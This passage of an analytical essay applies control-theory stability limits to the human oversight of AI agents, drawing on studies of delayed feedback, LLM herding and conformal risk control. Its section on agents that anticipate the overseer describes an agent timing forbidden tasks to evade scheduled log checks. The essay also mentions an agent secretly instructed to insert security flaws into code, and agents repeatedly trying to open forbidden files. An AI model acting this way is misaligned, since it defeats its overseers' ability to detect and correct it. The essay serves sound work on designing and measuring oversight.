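
The limits on delay in this account come mostly from equations, machines, markets and simulated agents. Applying them to the oversight of a real AI system takes an argument with four premises:

1. Oversight is a feedback loop.
2. People can measure the loop's delay and gain.
3. The AI system responds to correction in a regular way.
4. Instability is a harm worth avoiding.

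If all four premises hold, overseers should use the limits from control theory when they choose how fast and how strongly to correct. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues more broadly that control theory should be central to AI alignment research. Its worked example uses linear equations with Gaussian noise, so it does not test these premises on a real model.

### Harms that happen once

If an agent publishes a company's secrets, no later correction can make them secret again. Critics can therefore object that the first premise fails for the harms that matter most.

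The objection is right for a single irreversible harm, where no stability limit is involved. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of doing something catastrophic. An overseer who watches for a month has a 97% chance of seeing nothing to correct. A hold helps if it lasts longer than the overseer's reaction delay.

But many irreversible harms have recurring precursors. If an agent tries to open forbidden files ten times a day and a classifier blocks every attempt, the overseer can tighten permissions and see whether the attempts become less frequent. The premise then holds for the rate of attempts, even though one successful attempt could do permanent damage.

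### Delays that depend on the workload

Review delays grow when alarms pile up, so a company that measures them in a quiet month may underestimate them. *Stability and oscillation of linear delay differential equations* (2020) extends a classical result by Myshkis, Lillo and Yorke on varying delays. In the first-order loop from earlier, errors die out however the delay varies, as long as the gain times the longest delay stays below 1.5. The limit for a constant delay is π/2, or about 1.57, so allowing for any pattern of variation lowers the limit by less than 5%.

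With a gain of 0.5 per hour, the delay can therefore vary freely as long as it stays below 3 hours. But a review queue may have no maximum delay. Because the theorem also allows the gain to change, the overseer could add up the gain it has applied since its newest reading was taken, and stop adjusting the settings when the total approaches 1.5. At 0.5 per hour, an overseer who wants some margin would pause once the newest reading is 2.5 hours old and resume when a fresher one arrives. This rule would be dangerous if the problem grew during the pause.

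### A budget that delay shares with other changes

Even a constant, well-measured delay does not settle whether a loop is stable if the agent or its rules change in the meantime. Eslami and Yu derive a condition that covers delay, adaptation and switching together:

γ > L₁ρ + L₂η + βτ + ln(ν₁)/T₁ + ln(ν₂)/T₂

Here γ (gamma) is the rate at which errors shrink when nothing else changes, and τ is the longest total delay. The agent adapts its parameters at a speed of at most ρ and revises its goals or design at a speed of at most η (eta). T₁ is the average time between switches from one control rule to another, and T₂ is the average time between reorganisations of the agent's workflow. A switch can multiply the measured error by up to ν₁ (nu), and a reorganisation by up to ν₂. The constants L₁, L₂ and β (beta) determine how much the speeds and delays reduce the rate at which errors shrink.

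Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget, because every mechanism uses up part of γ. Their simulated system switches between two control modes, with γ = 0.609 per second, β = 2.5 and ν = 2.2. Without adaptation, the condition gives these limits:

| Total delay (seconds) | Average time between switches that guarantees stability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | More than 1.3 seconds |
| 0.1 | More than 2.2 seconds |
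| 0.2 | More than 7.2 seconds |
| 0.25 | No guarantee at any switching rate |

In the simulations without delay, the limit was close to the predicted 1.3 seconds, although the paper gives it as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another. The limit rose as the delay increased.

Eslami and Yu then tested the whole budget with two runs. In the first, adaptation used 0.120 of the budget, delay 0.075 and switching 0.197, which left a margin of 0.217, and the system settled. In the second, the three used 2.800, 0.500 and 1.971, for a margin of −4.662, and the system diverged.

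These two extreme runs only weakly support the formula. The second run combined faster adaptation, faster switching and a longer delay, so it cannot show which of them caused the divergence. Also, in the equations printed for these runs, the adapting parameter does not act on the system's state.

Eslami and Yu's theorem guarantees stability only when the margin is positive, but a loop with a negative margin may be stable too. The margin may therefore be a less reliable leading indicator of instability than they claim. With the matrices they give, each of the two modes is stable at any delay if it runs alone, but the budget would guarantee stability only for delays below 0.24 seconds.

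They also acknowledge that the constants may be hard to establish for language models, so for AI oversight the budget is more useful as a warning than as a calculation. A company that changes its agent's model every month and its permission rules every week should leave more room for delay than one that changes neither. If separate teams control the model, the rules and the review process, no team can check the budget alone.

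The paper also proves that a gap between thresholds limits how often a rule can switch. Suppose the overseer of the price agent tightens permissions when traffic exceeds 120 requests per hour and relaxes them only when it falls below 80. If the request rate can change by at most 10 per hour each hour, at least four hours pass between switches.

### How strongly models respond

Gain is harder to measure than delay because it depends on both how strongly the overseer responds to a given error and how much the agent's behaviour changes as a result. If a reviewer removes one site an hour for every 20 surplus requests, and each removed site lowers traffic by 10 requests, the gain is 0.5 per hour. A new model that made up half of the lost requests on other sites would cut the gain to 0.25, even with the same reviewer.

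Models can respond very differently to the same signal. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, running on 13 models, take turns recommending songs based on their lyrics. Some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each of the 48 songs, and others did not.

Hashemi and colleagues measured how far the visible counts shifted each model's recommendations from the choices it made independently, and used data from an earlier experiment to calculate the same measure for people. When the most popular songs came first in the list, GPT-5's recommendations shifted about as much as people's choices did, while Gemma 3 4B's shifted more than eight times as much. More capable models' recommendations generally shifted less, so the response to a signal may change with each new model.

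These figures are only a proxy for gain. Each recommendation raised the count that later agents saw, so a small difference between two models could grow over a run. The measure also grows roughly with the square of a small shift. Both effects exaggerate the difference between models in how strongly a single agent responds to the count. An experimenter could isolate that response by showing agents randomly chosen counts and recording how much more often they recommend a song when its count is higher.

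The shift also depended on how the signal was presented. Ordering the list by popularity, instead of only displaying the counts, increased the shift in 12 of the 13 models. Letting agents assess 12 songs instead of four reduced the shift. A gain measured with one dashboard or set of instructions may therefore be wrong for another.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a system's response to anomalies depends on the software around the model, and that upgrading the model does not improve that response. This is plausible for how quickly the software detects an anomaly and sends a correction, but how far the correction changes behaviour also depends on the model.

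Measuring how a model responds to feedback is difficult but possible. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) measured how ten versions of language models changed their actions in response to feedback. It used 12 commands to trace each response curve, with 24 cases to find the pattern and another 48 to confirm it. An overseer could use the same approach to test whether asking for twice the change produces twice the effect.

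### Agents that anticipate the overseer

One objection to the third premise concerns the complexity of AI systems. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) points out that control methods rely on explicit mathematical descriptions of a system, which makes them hard to transfer to AI in general. Perrier replies that engineers have methods for uncertain systems and that even approximate models can give useful bounds.

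That reply works only if someone can put limits on the uncertainty. Du and Chan assume such limits for language models that supervise machines. For verifier agents, *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) warns that users of its linear model must separately establish the resting state and how the system responds near it. But an overseer can control one quantity without modeling billions of parameters. For the price agent, the overseer only needs to know how traffic responds to changes in the list of sites, as long as that response stays roughly the same.

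An agent's response to oversight can change if it anticipates the overseer. Suppose an agent has learned that a reviewer checks the logs at nine every morning. If it starts a forbidden task just after the check, it has nearly 24 hours before anyone notices. The traffic the reviewer sees at nine may look stable.

The reviewer could instead check at random times, averaging once a day. A 20-hour task would then escape notice 43% of the time instead of always. A six-hour task would still escape notice 78% of the time, so unpredictable timing helps mainly against long tasks. More frequent checks or a hold on risky actions would help more.

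Itkin's simulated agents exploited periods of low alarm without such planning. Control theory applies less well to agents that plan, because they respond to the overseer's rule as well as to each correction, so a gain measured under one rule describes their behavior only under that rule. Anticipation makes delay limits less reliable, but overseers also have another reason to react quickly, since a longer delay gives the agent more time to act unnoticed. Relying on a stability window at long delays is also risky, because the agent could change the rhythm that the window depends on.

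### Stable at the wrong level

Critics can object to the fourth premise that a stable loop may hold a system in a bad state. In the herding study, songs that gained an early lead tended to keep it. When songs appeared in order of popularity, in all 13 models the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did. Popularity moved closer to independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 groups of people, but the change averaged about zero among language models when popular songs came first. The counts updated after every agent, so delay cannot explain the failure, and faster feedback would not have fixed it.

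Lowering the gain to keep a loop stable can increase a lasting error. Suppose new sites keep joining the price agent's list, which raises traffic by 5 requests per hour each hour. With a gain of 0.5, traffic settles 10 above target, where the corrections balance the increase. If the reaction delay rises to four hours and the overseer lowers the gain to 0.092 to avoid overshoot, traffic settles 54 above target.

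Engineers can remove a lasting error of this kind with integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors as well as the current one. As long as traffic stays above target, the sum keeps growing and the correction gets stronger. Responding to the sum adds lag, so the loop usually tolerates less delay. Integral control also cannot help if the company has chosen the wrong target or counts the wrong thing. Stability is therefore worth pursuing only alongside a separate check that the target is right.

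### An average that survives the delay

The main counterweight to the whole argument is a proof that delay hardly matters in the long run. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati describe an agent that proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be. A group of overseer models scores the same actions. The more an action's scores differ from those of a safe default, the larger its penalty. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, where λ (here a caution setting) changes after every report:

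new λ = old λ + s·(loss − α)

The loss is 1 for a violation and 0 for a safe action, α is the share of violations the company accepts, and s is the step size. The setting thus reflects the sum of all past errors. *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) describes summing errors in a related method as equivalent to integral control. The guarantee therefore comes from a feedback controller.

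If every report arrives within D rounds, the average loss over rounds 0 to t is at most

α + (C + D + 1)/(t + 1)

where C is the distance from the starting value of λ to a fully cautious one, measured in steps of size s. At that fully cautious value, the system always picks the safe default, so new violations stop. At most D + 1 rounds can have violations whose reports have not yet changed the setting, so the delay adds only a fixed amount to the total. As the rounds accumulate, that amount matters less and less.

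With α = 5%, C = 10 and D = 20, the guaranteed limit is 36% after 100 rounds, 8.1% after 1,000 and 5.3% after 10,000. The delay accounts for 20 percentage points of the limit after 100 rounds, but only 0.2 after 10,000.

None of this rules out oscillation, because an average does not depend on the order of the losses. To see this, take a simple case from the paper and add a delay. The agent has one tempting but harmful action, which it always takes when λ is below a threshold and never takes otherwise. With α = 5%, the system settles into these cycles:

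| Delay of reports (rounds) | Violations in a row | Safe rounds before the next violation | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| 20 | 22 | 418 | 5% |
| 100 | 106 | 2,014 | 5% |

With a 20-round delay, λ keeps falling while the first violations go unreported. It then keeps rising after the violations have stopped, and takes hundreds of safe rounds to come back down. A smaller step size does not help, because it slows the rise and the fall equally. Each burst of violations exceeds the permitted losses by 20.9, just under the excess of D + 1 = 21 that the proof allows.

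Real swings would probably be smaller, because different situations tempt an agent at different values of λ. Still, *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes the same mechanism in related methods, where delayed feedback can increase overshoot because the system makes several predictions before anyone sees the effect of an update.

Whether the bursts matter depends on how the harm adds up. If every violation does the same damage, 22 in a row are no worse than 22 spread over 440 rounds. Under the guarantee, the fourth premise then fails for that loop, because oscillation does no extra damage. But if a website can cope with one overload and crashes after ten in a row, the same average violation rate could mean either isolated overloads or an outage.

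*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a related method that splits the updates into interleaved sequences, much like the threads in delayed-response games. Each sequence waits for the result of its last update before making another. This prevents repeated correction, but in the example above, sequences that started at the same setting would still fail one after another. They would need different starting settings to spread the violations out.

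The guarantee also holds only if every report arrives. A review team that loses cases when it is busy would break this assumption. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that existing risk-control methods for delayed feedback ignore limits on how many cases someone can track. Overman and Bayati say their method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method's rule relaxes a little after every safe round, so it may keep relaxing until another violation happens.

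The method did well in tests with immediate reports. On 300 programming tasks, Overman and Bayati gave an agent secret instructions to insert a security flaw into its most thorough solution about half the time. With a 5% target, the system chose a flawed solution in 5.0% of tasks, compared with 55% without oversight, but it also solved fewer tasks (14.3% instead of 29.0%). They proved the result for delayed reports but did not test delay in these experiments, so the size of the bursts in practice is unknown.

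### Measuring a real loop

To apply any of these limits, a company needs to know the whole distribution of its reaction delays. It can record how long each part takes, from logging to enforcement, but these records leave out problems that nobody noticed. Harmless test events planted at known times would reveal both slow and missed detections. The company should plant them in busy periods as well as quiet ones. If it plants 60 events and all of them are corrected, there is a 95% chance that the slowest correction takes longer than 95% of all corrections do.

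A reviewer can measure how the agent responds to strictness by changing it slightly. Suppose the price agent's traffic varies by about 10 requests from hour to hour, and the reviewer alternates between the usual list of sites and one that should lower traffic by 5 requests an hour. If the hourly readings are independent, 200 hours with each list are enough to measure the effect to within about 20%. A list that should lower traffic by 10 would need only 50 hours with each for the same relative precision, but the larger change might provoke a different kind of response. The reviewer should not correct for the change during the test, since that would hide part of its effect.

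To measure the reviewer's response separately, the company could show reviewers old cases with slightly altered traffic figures and record how much their decisions change. Multiplying the two responses gives the gain. An agent that recognises the test may behave differently during it, so the company should compare the result with what happens after ordinary corrections.

If traffic already oscillates, the company can check whether the period is about four times the reaction delay, then temporarily halve the gain. In a first-order loop, an oscillation caused by the delay should then die out, while one with an outside cause should continue.

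The company also needs to know how long its information stays useful. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors help predict new ones. In their simulations, this ratio explained performance well when errors faded at a steady rate, but less well for two other patterns. In the earlier example of random traffic, full correction did more harm than good when the ratio was above 0.69.

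A loop may give some warning before it becomes unstable. As a system approaches instability, disturbances fade more slowly, so each reading resembles the one before it more closely. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in 247 flights of a small drone with healthy or damaged propellers, using the correlation between successive readings of rotor speed. The correlation was higher than in an undamaged flight 76% of the time with 15% damage to a propeller, and 59% of the time with 10% damage.

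The method needs no model of the system, but it requires readings from a healthy period for comparison and does not show how close the danger is. In a loop that oscillates, the interval between readings also matters. If the price agent's traffic rises and falls on a 12-hour cycle, readings one hour apart are closely correlated, but readings three hours apart are almost uncorrelated, so a monitor that used only the three-hour readings could miss the warning.

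Suppose these tests give a gain of 0.3 per hour, accurate to within 20%, and a longest delay of three hours. The gain times the delay is then 0.9, and at most 1.08, so the first-order loop may overshoot but should settle. If a new model responded twice as strongly, the product would be about 1.8 and the swings could grow. The company should therefore repeat the strictness test after every model change, before the reviewer resumes correcting at the old strength.
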